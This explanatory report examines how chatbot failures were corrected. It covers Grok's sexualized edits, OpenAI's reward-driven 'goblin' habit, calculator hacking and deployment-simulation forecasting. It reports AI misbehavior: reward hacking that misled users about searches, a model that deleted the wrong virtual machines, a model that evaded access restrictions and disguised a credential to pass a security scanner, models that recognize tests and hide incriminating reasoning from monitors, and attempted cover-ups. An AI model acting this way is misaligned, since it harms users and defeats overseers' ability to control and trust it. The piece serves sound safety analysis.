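The next large public failure came around the start of 2026, when X users asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, to put them in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok complied. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and estimated that at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about three million sexualized images of men, women or children, including some 23,000 that appeared to depict children (Gilmour, 2026, *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month, according to research*).

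X first limited the image tool to paying users. Henry Ajder, a deepfake expert, told Fortune (2026) that this was a "blunt instrument" that would not stop the images, since anyone could pay for a month. On January 14 X said it had blocked the @grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing. South West Londoner reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in the campaigners' sample were still on X a day later.

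The July fault involved an old instruction that had been reattached, but this time Grok was doing what its users asked with a tool the company had given them. An ordinary tester could have predicted the requests, and sexual deepfakes were already a well-known problem. The British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation on January 12. According to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026), the investigation would examine, among other things, whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service.

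A milder fault followed in August 2026, when Grok gave users nonsensical replies. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes them to a technical glitch.

### What xAI corrected

xAI did correct the instructions. It deleted the reattached lines and, by its own account, reran simulations of the threads that had set Grok off. There is no sign in the later incidents of another outburst on the scale of July 8. The safeguards against rogue employees may have worked too, since xAI did not blame an unauthorized edit again. The filter it announced on July 8 was potentially more useful than either, because a check on Grok's posts can stop hate speech whatever caused it.

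The evidence that xAI corrected its release process is weak. The company said it already tested Grok before each change on X, including against the kinds of people who post there, but it did not say whether it had tested the July 7 update. It announced "additional observability systems and pre-release processes" without describing them. Fortune (2025) noted that Grok 4 came out without the safety report that leading developers usually publish. That launch came three days before xAI announced these changes, so it is evidence of how the company worked at the time, not evidence that the changes failed.

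The images are a better test because they came about six months later, from the same company on the same platform, and the likely misuse was easier to foresee than the effect of forgotten instructions. Whatever xAI had added to its process did not prevent millions of these images or stop them promptly.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published that June, promises a full risk assessment of the company's most advanced models at least once a year and says it may run smaller evaluations in between. An annual assessment would be unlikely to catch a software update like the one of July 7, which changed Grok's behavior overnight without any new model. To catch that, xAI would have to test the complete public system, with the exact prompt and tools it is about to use, every time it changes any part of it.

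## The spread of the word "goblin" through OpenAI's models, 2025–2026

Between late 2025 and the spring of 2026, OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. ChatGPT might call a bug in someone's code a goblin, or warn of goblins hidden in an insurance policy. The habit was harmless, but OpenAI investigated it and published figures for most steps of the diagnosis, which neither Microsoft nor xAI had done for their much worse failures.

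### The first counts

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began looking into the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to check those words too. OpenAI found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but it did not consider this especially alarming.

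That reaction was fairly natural. A 175% rise means the word appeared 2.75 times as often, but a rare word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, and any new model will use some words much more than the last one did. OpenAI has not said how common the word "goblin" was before the rise.

The goblins were much harder to overlook in GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, pants2, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, complained that the word turned up in over half of their conversations. In one chat it appeared three times in four messages, once in a description of a document as "hiding exclusions like little goblins". Barron Roth, a product manager, counted more than 20 unprompted mentions, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Slashdot's *ChatGPT Became So Obsessed With Goblins That OpenAI Had to Intervene*. OpenAI's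 staff had also noticed the increase, and this time they looked for the cause.

### Tracing the habit to a reward

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to let users choose between personalities for ChatGPT. One of these was "Nerdy". In its system prompt, OpenAI told the model to be a playful, wise mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language".

OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 27 times its share of responses. The other personalities produced 97.5% of responses and 33.3% of the mentions, so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response from the rest. OpenAI took this as evidence against a broad internet trend, which should have affected all the personalities more evenly.

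OpenAI suspected that its training was amplifying the word "goblin", because the word had become more common from one model to the next. The Nerdy prompt was also an obvious possible cause, since it included an instruction to use playful language, and the people who chose Nerdy may have talked about fantasy games more than other users did.

To check, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to compare answers that models had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with "goblin" or "gremlin" and without either word. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, it tended to give higher scores to the answers containing those words. Differences in what users asked about can't explain this result, because the answers compared were for the same task.

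If mentioning goblins had no effect on the reward, we would expect outputs that mentioned them to score higher in roughly half of the datasets. OpenAI did not say how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. But even a small advantage could have mattered, as it may have with the thumbs-up signal in GPT-4o.

The audit doesn't show whether the reward favored mentions of creatures themselves. It may have favored playful answers, which happened to mention goblins more often. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and scoring them again. In either case, training would have reinforced the use of "goblin" along with the playful style.

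The origin of the models' goblin habit is also unclear. Reinforcement learning can only reward a word that the model already uses occasionally, and OpenAI conceded that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger who searched their own chat history, traced it back to GPT-4o. The blogger had at first taken it for a deliberate imitation of humor on Tumblr, a blogging site where people often call themselves goblins, and noted a reported 2024 deal for OpenAI to train on Tumblr's data. One person's chats are weak evidence, but if they are typical, the Nerdy reward amplified an existing habit.

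### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the model used the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the uses of "goblin" appeared under other personalities. The company therefore tracked how often the model used the words during training, with and without that prompt, and found that the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. All the personalities run on the same trained network, so a change made while training one can affect the others.

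OpenAI also described a feedback loop that could have made the spread worse. The company rewards playful answers, some of which mention goblins, so the model writes more answers that mention them. OpenAI then trains the same model, or a later one, to imitate some of the model's answers, including ones with goblins, which makes goblins still more likely to appear.

Suppose a model mentions goblins in 1 of every 1,000 ordinary answers and 40 of every 1,000 Nerdy ones (these numbers are invented). The developer collects 10,000 good answers for the next round of training, including 1,000 Nerdy ones. About 49 of these answers will mention goblins, 9 ordinary and 40 Nerdy. If the model learns from them without connecting the goblins to the Nerdy prompt, it will mention goblins in about 5 of every 1,000 ordinary answers, five times as often as before. The developer may then collect answers from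 this model and repeat the process.

OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the data it had used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The goblin and gremlin examples show that a feedback loop was possible, but not how much of the spread came from training on reused answers and how much from the original reinforcement learning.

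The habit also spread less evenly among ChatGPT's users than it had during training. A chart from OpenAI compares goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 with those in GPT-5.2:

| Personality | Change in "goblin" mentions | GPT-5.4 rate as a multiple of GPT-5.2's |
|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% | about 40 |
| Quirky | +737% | about 8 |
| Friendly | +265% | about 3.7 |
| Default | +64% | about 1.6 |
| Efficient and Professional | decrease | below 1 |

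If the rates had risen in proportion here too, Default would have mentioned goblins about 40 times as often as before. But one set of figures comes from samples during training, and the other from real conversations with two finished models. Other training may have reduced the habit in ordinary conversations, and instructions to be efficient or professional probably discourage mentions of goblins. Still, the chart suggests that the habit spread most to the personalities that resembled Nerdy.

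A later experiment helps explain when a habit spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on answers that always included the word "goblin". They put the same system prompt before every training example, then measured how often the model used the word under other prompts. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B under "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread almost fully to the other prompts. The model mentioned goblins in 60% of its answers under the training prompt and 51% under the others.

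By contrast, after training under a prompt called "Playful Mentor", the model used "goblin" more under that prompt than under the others, by about 62 percentage points. This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account, since the Nerdy personality was also a playful mentor and its use of "goblin" did spread beyond that personality.

Another of the experiments may resolve this. The researchers first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then trained it under a more specific one. The average gap in goblin mentions between the training prompt and the others was 4.8 points, compared with 63.5 without the first stage, because the second stage increased mentions about equally under every prompt. If a developer's ordinary training data already contained some mentions of goblins, as OpenAI's did, rewarding them in one personality might therefore increase them in every personality.

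Zhao and colleagues think that a model has a default character, the helpful assistant, which influences how it behaves in every other role. If so, training that changes this character should affect behavior widely, while training in a very different role should have more contained effects. They compared the models' internal activity under different prompts and found this pattern, on average, across 120 trained models and four kinds of behavior. The models were small, and the goblin experiments used direct examples, whereas OpenAI had used a reward, so the experiments show only how the habit could have spread in ChatGPT.

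The researchers also tested containing such habits by penalizing the model during training for departing from its original answers when it had no system prompt. In the Llama experiment, this reduced the rate of goblins under other prompts from 51% to 6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64%.

They then tried a similar penalty in reinforcement learning, using programming problems that a model could cheat on by writing its own fake test. Without the penalty, a model trained under one prompt cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers, depending on the prompt used afterwards, even when that prompt explicitly forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in at most 0.2% and kept most of its improvement in programming. OpenAI might have kept the word "goblin" from spreading this way if it had acted early enough. But the penalty preserves whatever the model did at the start,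 so it would not remove the word from a model that already overused it.

### The fixes and GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4's reasoning version dropped sharply. OpenAI also removed the reward that favored creatures, and it filtered examples with creature words out of its training data. These last two changes dealt with the apparent cause and should have helped any model trained afterwards.

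The fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. When Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters, he got something closer to a goblin, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

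OpenAI released the model anyway and added a line to the model's instructions in Codex: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or any other creature that wasn't clearly relevant. OpenAI had posted the instructions on GitHub, where readers found the line, written twice, before the company had explained it (Gizmodo, *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us*). Willison (2026) quoted it on April 28, and OpenAI published its investigation the next day.

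Jeremy Laird of PC Gamer called the instruction a "band aid" and doubted that OpenAI had addressed the root cause. He was right about GPT-5.5, whose training had not changed. Arena, the company behind Chatbot Arena, ran GPT-5.5 without the instruction and plotted the use of creature words across successive GPT models, which it said confirmed the habit. For later models, however, OpenAI had done more than add an instruction.

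Outsiders had trouble diagnosing the fault. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post written just before OpenAI's explanation, describes about an hour of simple tests. When asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, without a system prompt, GPT-5.5 said "giraffe" every time, while the older GPT-5.2 said "goblin" five times. GPT-5.5 also didn't mention goblins in any of ten answers about what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure.

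The author concluded that the results were evidence against human feedback in training as the cause, and leaned toward a habit that coding sometimes brought out. OpenAI then blamed a training reward. The author added a note that the blogger Scott Alexander had been right to guess that training had exaggerated a few human raters' taste for goblins. His guess was close, though OpenAI did not say that the reward's bias toward goblins came from human raters.

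The tests were reasonable, but the prompts were requests for animals and favorite words, while the habit was using goblins as metaphors in longer explanations. Ten answers are also too few to detect something that happens in one answer out of a hundred. OpenAI had millions of real conversations to count and could sort them by personality.

By November, OpenAI's staff had already counted uses of "goblin", and dividing the count by personality would have been a small extra step. If Nerdy was already responsible for most of them, the company might have found the reward four months earlier and kept it out of GPT-5.5's training. We don't know whether it was, or exactly when that training began. But OpenAI had judged the habit by how much harm a few goblins could do, which was very little, and it couldn't tell from this whether the cause was still affecting training. A company can't investigate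 every word that becomes more popular, but it would make sense to spend an afternoon on one that users and a safety researcher have both noticed, especially when the next model will learn from the current one's answers.

### Later models

OpenAI does not seem to have published a goblin count for any model after GPT-5.5, so the evidence on later models is indirect. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". It suggests instructing the model to avoid "delve", "leverage", "Bottom Line:" and other stock expressions, and the list includes no creatures. If goblins were still common, OpenAI would probably have included them.

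This modestly supports the view that removing the reward and filtering the data worked. Comparing how often "goblin" appears in ordinary conversations with GPT-6 and with GPT-5.2 would give better evidence, and OpenAI could do this easily because it has already counted the word for earlier models. The guide does show that new models still develop verbal tics and that OpenAI still advises developers to suppress them with a prompt.

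## Calculator hacking and the attempt to find failures before release

Besides the goblins, GPT-5.1 had another odd habit, calculator hacking. Its reasoning version, GPT-5.1 Thinking, sometimes used its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had run a search.

The company classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what the developer meant to reward. This could happen, for example, if training favored answers that used the search tool, whether or not the search was useful. The model could then earn the reward easily by typing a simple sum into the tool.

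The habit probably did little direct harm, but it misled users about where an answer came from, and they have more reason to believe one they think ChatGPT has looked up. It was also harder to spot than threats or flattery, because the answer itself could be good. Software developers had a better chance of noticing it because they can see a record of the model's searches. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *What is oai-calculator and why is GPT calling it often?*, a developer reports a web search for "calculator: 1+1". The search was causing errors in their software, and they wondered whether the model was checking its connection. This looks a lot like calculator hacking, though the link is an inference.

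According to OpenAI's figures, calculator hacking was the most frequent misaligned behavior in GPT-5.1. The rate fell to 11 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 but rose to about 35 in GPT-5.4. OpenAI was not tracking the behavior when it released GPT-5.1. It has since developed a method, Deployment Simulation, that it hopes will reveal such faults before release.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

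*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and tests it on four of OpenAI's models. Two of the researchers, Williams and Carroll, also worked on the 2024 experiments in which a small model learned to manipulate simulated users.

Suppose OpenAI wants to replace model A with model B. It picks user messages at random from recent conversations with A, deletes A's answer to each message and everything after it, and has B answer instead.

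Next, an automated audit searches B's answers for kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI has not seen before. OpenAI can add any that turn up to the list of behaviors it tracks. For each behavior on the list, a grader model follows a fixed set of instructions to count the answers that show it. If 20 answers in 100,000 show the behavior, OpenAI forecasts the same rate in real use. After B's release, the company applies the same instructions to real conversations with B and compares the resulting rate with the forecast.

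Most safety tests use deliberately difficult prompts, so they are a poor measure of how often ordinary users will run into a fault. Replayed conversations cover what people actually asked about. Unlike most test scores, they also produce a forecast that can turn out to be wrong.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers tracked 20 behaviors. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as sexual content or unsafe help with self-harm, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as lying about tools.

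The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts on March 6, before the release, but later improved its software and registered new ones on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revised forecasts were blind, but they came too late to influence the launch.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a test for disallowed content, called Challenging Prompts, that it used in launch decisions. The test consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Over the three releases, the real rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of 1.5 or more 13 times. The simulations gave the right direction of change for 12 of these (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%).

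Three of the older test's six misses concerned extremist content. Models never failed the test's prompts on this topic, so it predicted no change each time, while the failure rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. A fixed test stops being informative once models no longer fail it. If we count smaller changes too, the simulations' lead is less impressive, with 20 correct predictions out of 27 against the older test's 16.

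The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of about 15 or 7.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted rates of misbehavior about as well as assuming that they would be the same as GPT-5.2's. The simulation was closer than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviors, and it was no better on the overall measure that the team had chosen in advance. It was closer on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9. OpenAI emphasizes the behaviors that changed more, which is reasonable because a developer most needs warning of large changes, but nobody knows before a release which behaviors those will be.

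Williams and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses. After seeing the outcomes, they also found and corrected two mistakes that had favored their method. The table shows some of their results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
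| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was very accurate. It predicted that the behavior would roughly triple, which GPT-5.2's record alone would not have shown. The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20. OpenAI expected the behavior to almost disappear, but it more than tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

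To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This removes any difference in what users were asking, so any remaining error must come from the simulation itself. Most of the largest errors remained, including the one for calculator hacking. The team suspects the main reason was that it generated the answers with different software from ChatGPT's, which it says it has since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is encouraging, because a company can improve its own software more easily than it can predict its users. But a developer relying on the April forecasts would have thought calculator hacking was nearly over.

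### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness makes good test results harder to trust, and it is becoming more common. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, compared early and late versions of a model from the same training run. Evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% of cases. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that such awareness had already influenced the results of alignment tests.

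Replayed conversations should be harder for a model to recognize as tests, since real people wrote the messages for their own purposes. Williams and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of conversations and tests and asking it to identify the tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It recognized 99% to 100% of conventional tests, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question.

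If a model recognizes a test of whether it will scheme against its developer, it may hide its misconduct. Recognizing a mathematics exam is fairly harmless, because the model has no reason to hide misconduct there. In 26.8% of scheming tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that its alignment was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

These results are strong, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own earlier conversations. When OpenAI simulates a release, the new model continues a conversation in which another model's answers are attributed to it. The new model might detect the substitution, and the experiment could not show whether it would.

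### Rare failures and unmeasured ones

Even a model that suspects nothing will show a rare fault only if the sample is large enough. If a fault occurs in a proportion p of answers and a developer examines N answers chosen independently, the chance of seeing it at least once is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The term (1 − p) is the chance that one answer is free of the fault, and raising it to the power N gives the chance that all N answers are. For a fault that occurs once in 200,000 messages, a sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of containing an example. A sample of 200,000 has a 63% chance, and the developer needs about 600,000 for a 95% chance. As a rule of thumb, a 95% chance requires an N of about 3/p.

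OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million messages would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million messages. Yet if each of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users sent one message a week, the fault would occur about 80 times a week.

In practice a single example may not be enough, because someone has to recognize it as a fault. If d is the chance of recognizing an example, the chance of finding the fault becomes 1 − (1 − pd)^N. When d is small, the developer needs a proportionately larger sample, and when d is zero, no sample is large enough. For example, the flattery of April 2025 was so common that any few hundred conversations would have contained it, but OpenAI's release tests did not measure it.

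A developer can therefore deal with rare faults by spending more on computing, or by oversampling the kinds of conversation where they are likely. Neither helps with faults that nobody is measuring. For those, OpenAI relies on the open-ended audit. Williams and colleagues report that the audit would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, but they call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behavior that they already knew about when they checked.

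The result has some independent support. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 Thinking showed calculator hacking in these too, at a rate similar to that in real use. These conversations took place long before the model existed, so old conversations can reveal a new model's faults. Because WildChat is public, outside researchers can also use the method, though less accurately. Across three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent data. Predictions from the public data were much worse for faults involving tools and long tasks, which people rarely gave chatbots in 2023.

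OpenAI audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release and found no new kind of misbehavior. The researchers concluded that no new kind was occurring in more than about one answer in 35,000, assuming that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. The conversations came from two weeks in March 2026, when GPT-5.4's habit of mentioning goblins was near its peak, so they almost certainly contained many such mentions. But the audit looked for misalignment and was not set up to treat silly metaphors as a possible sign of a faulty reward.

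### Whether it would have caught the sycophantic update

The study's 20 behaviors don't include sycophancy. The nearest are "Mental Health", which covers reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, and "Emotional Reliance", which covers encouraging a harmful dependence on the chatbot. A grader might have counted the reply that congratulated someone for stopping their medication under one of these headings, but praise for a foolish business plan fits neither. If OpenAI had used exactly this list in April 2025, it could have measured a small increase in two rare behaviors and missed the widespread flattery.

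The open-ended audit would have had a better chance of catching the sycophancy. The faulty update, HH, often broke the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy, so an auditor checking answers against that document would have had reason to flag them. But the auditor would itself have been a language model from early 2025, and it might have judged the flattering answers favorably.

A grader written for sycophancy would very probably have caught HH. OpenAI says that the method can measure any property of a model. The company would only have had to replay a few thousand conversations with the old and new versions and compare the answers. One answer per conversation would have been enough, because HH began flattering people immediately. A company that thought of writing such a grader could also have used an existing test for sycophancy, but replaying real conversations would have shown how often the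 new version was going to flatter ordinary users.

Generating only one answer is a more serious limitation for the harms that built up over weeks, because the user in a replay never responds to the new model and a delusional spiral has no chance to develop. Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments. That may hold on average for the behaviors they tracked but not for delusions, which people develop in unusually long conversations.

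For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted a slight fall in both of the behaviors closest to sycophancy, but both became more common. Emotional reliance rose to about two and a half times its previous rate. The cause may have been the faulty simulation software rather than the single answer, but either way OpenAI would have received no warning.

The study also covers only models that reason before answering, which the GPT-4o of April 2025 did not do. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the vast majority of ChatGPT use is at the lowest reasoning settings. The method may well work at those settings too, but its accuracy there is largely untested.

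### GPT-5.6 and later models

OpenAI changed its forecasting method for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. It simulated both the new model and the old one and compared the two simulations. Previously, it had compared a simulation of the new model with the real record of the old one. With the new method, an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts about the same amount of disallowed content as before, with two exceptions. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and bad responses about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI also expected the model to make fewer false claims of having finished work. Some of these differences may be noise, because the company's statistical test would flag about one in ten behaviors as changed even if none had.

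The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, and the audit found no new kind of misbehavior. This is the best available sign that OpenAI has got rid of the behavior, but the earlier simulation had found only about one case in 21. If GPT-5.6 Sol did it as often as GPT-5.4, and the simulation were still that insensitive, a sample of 100,000 answers would have an 18% chance of containing no cases. OpenAI has improved the simulation since then, so that chance is probably lower. A count from real conversations would show whether the behavior is gone.

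OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 after release, because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. That is understandable for a new method, but this check distinguishes a forecast from an ordinary test score. The company said it would prioritize the check for future models.

OpenAI has had more success replaying its own employees' sessions with the coding tool Codex. These are difficult to replay because the model may edit files or delete data, and OpenAI can't let an untested model do this to real systems. It therefore has another language model simulate the tools, with access to a copy of the code as it stood at the time. In an early version, a judge model shown a real and a simulated session picked the simulated one as real 11.6% of the time. With the copy of the code and other aids, this rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing.

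Using this method, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. When it monitored its employees' real use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. In one case, a user authorized the model to delete three virtual machines. The model couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking. OpenAI released the model anyway, reasoning that such actions were still rare, and advised people to supervise it.

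For its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks. The monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. OpenAI had found a near-perfect match between real and simulated conversations with GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, but that match did not hold for a newer model doing harder work.

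OpenAI responded by counting only tasks in which neither model had mentioned being tested, and Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This helps, but it can't exclude cases in which a model suspected a test without writing that down. The monitor also judged the models partly by reading their reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor having less incriminating reasoning to flag.

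Apollo Research had the same problem in its own tests of Astra for deception and sabotage. At its highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned being evaluated in about half of the samples. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence that the model was or wasn't aligned.

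## What the corrections had in common and what made them possible

The companies responded to all five faults but differed in how fast they acted, how much they found out and how well their fixes lasted. For Grok, the table covers only the antisemitic posts of July 2025.

| Episode | Earliest known sign | Who raised the alarm | Release to first fix | Published cause | Kind of fix | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
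| Sydney | User's complaint 11 weeks before launch | Users, journalists | 10 days | Two likely triggers, no experiment | Cap on turns, refusals, probably retraining | Rare in Bing, anecdotes about other models |
| GPT-4o update | Testers' doubts before launch | Users | 3 days | Tentative diagnosis, no experiment | New system prompt, rollback, later retraining | Milder form in the restored version and GPT-5 |
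| Grok | Remarks about Jewish film executives days earlier | Users, xAI staff | 16 hours | Specific instructions, test results unpublished | Account suspended, instructions deleted, filter | Nothing on that scale, but different failures |
| Goblins | Rising word counts in November 2025 | Users, a safety researcher | About 4 months | Yes, with figures | Personality retired, reward removed, data filtered | Returned in GPT-5.5, no later counts |
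| Calculator hacking | Possibly a developer's report of odd searches | OpenAI | Unclear | Classed as reward hacking | Later models | Fell in GPT-5.2, tripled in GPT-5.4, absent from GPT-5.6 simulation |

Companies fixed the most embarrassing failures fastest, and none of those first fixes involved retraining. The goblins did almost no harm, so OpenAI took months to fix them, but it published better evidence about their cause than any company did for the other four failures. The speed of a fix mostly reflects how badly a company wanted the behavior to stop, and is a poor guide to how well it understood the cause.

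Speed also depends on when one starts counting. Microsoft capped Bing's conversations 10 days after the launch, but 86 days after Deepa Gupta's complaint.

Faults that came from training seem more likely to return than faults that came from instructions. The instructions that xAI deleted have not caused another outburst like the one in July. The flattery, the goblins and the calculator hacking came from training, and each turned up again in a model that OpenAI restored or released afterwards. Five cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Deleting an instruction stops it from affecting the next answer, but a trained habit is spread through a network that nobody can edit line by line, and may also be in the data for the next model.

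### What correction depended on

These fixes worked partly because the circumstances were favorable. Someone could see each failure, and enough people agreed that it was a failure. The company could reverse it while the harm was still limited, and the chatbot didn't resist the change or hide what it was doing.

People could see most of the failures because chatbots write for ordinary people. Users didn't need special access to notice that Bing was insulting them. Calculator hacking was harder to notice because the evidence was mostly in the record of searches. Ezell and colleagues expect this problem to grow with AI agents, systems that act through tools such as web browsers and email accounts. Investigators may need an agent's activity logs, system documentation and details of its tools to find the cause of a mistake. Public incident databases usually lack the more sensitive records because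 companies contribute to them voluntarily.

It was easier to agree that Grok's praise of Hitler was a failure than to agree about flattery, which users had preferred in OpenAI's A/B test. The company that owns a chatbot has the most say in what counts as a failure. Elon Musk, for example, treated Grok's answer about right-wing violence as a failure and set about changing it. An owner can use the same methods to remove faults and to remove accurate answers it dislikes.

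All five chatbots ran on computers that their companies controlled, so one change could reach every user. A developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) loses this ability because anyone can keep the old copy.

Even a company that can replace its model may be unable to undo what the model has done. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model it had been using internally for long tasks. During a test, the model got around restrictions on outside access and posted its work on a public website as a submission to a programming contest, although it had been told to share the results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and at least six later entries in the contest cite it. The post did no damage, and the contest benefited from it. But if the model had posted a password or a working cyberattack,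 closing the submission would have been just as ineffective.

The harm from Sydney was limited, mostly to frightening and annoying people. It is much more doubtful that the harm from GPT-4o was limited, because some heavy users were hospitalized or died, though nobody can be sure how many of these cases the chatbot caused.

None of the five chatbots seems to have tried to avoid correction. GPT-5.1 misrepresented its arithmetic as a search, but there is no sign that it did so to keep its developers from finding out. The model that OpenAI described in July 2026 is more worrying. When a security scanner blocked it from using a login credential, it disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. But it explained this openly to the user and in its written reasoning, which made the behavior easy to identify afterwards.

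Developers can't count on such openness. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies what happens inside a model's network, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude and other AI systems have attempted to cover up disallowed actions. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading its written reasoning may catch less than it used to.

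### OpenAI's argument for learning from use

People who favor iterative correction know that circumstances were favorable for the early chatbots. They argue that developers and governments can keep circumstances favorable while the systems improve.

For OpenAI, this depends on progress being gradual. In its 2025 statement on safety, the company says it used to expect one sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. People who expect such a leap can only practice for it by treating weak systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI says it did in 2019 when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. If systems improve step by step, each one is a reasonable guide to the next, and society has time to adapt.

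The July 2026 case complicates this because it shows that failures can change abruptly even while capability grows gradually. OpenAI's earlier models stopped when they met a restriction, but the new one kept trying and found a way around it in about an hour. Persistence is useful in itself, but the increase in it produced a kind of misbehavior that OpenAI's existing tests did not cover.

OpenAI can reply that iterative correction worked here. It had given the model to a limited number of its own staff and was monitoring its use, so it noticed the trouble and paused access. It then built tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can interrupt them. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions,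 and it judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. For several weeks after restoring access, it saw no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

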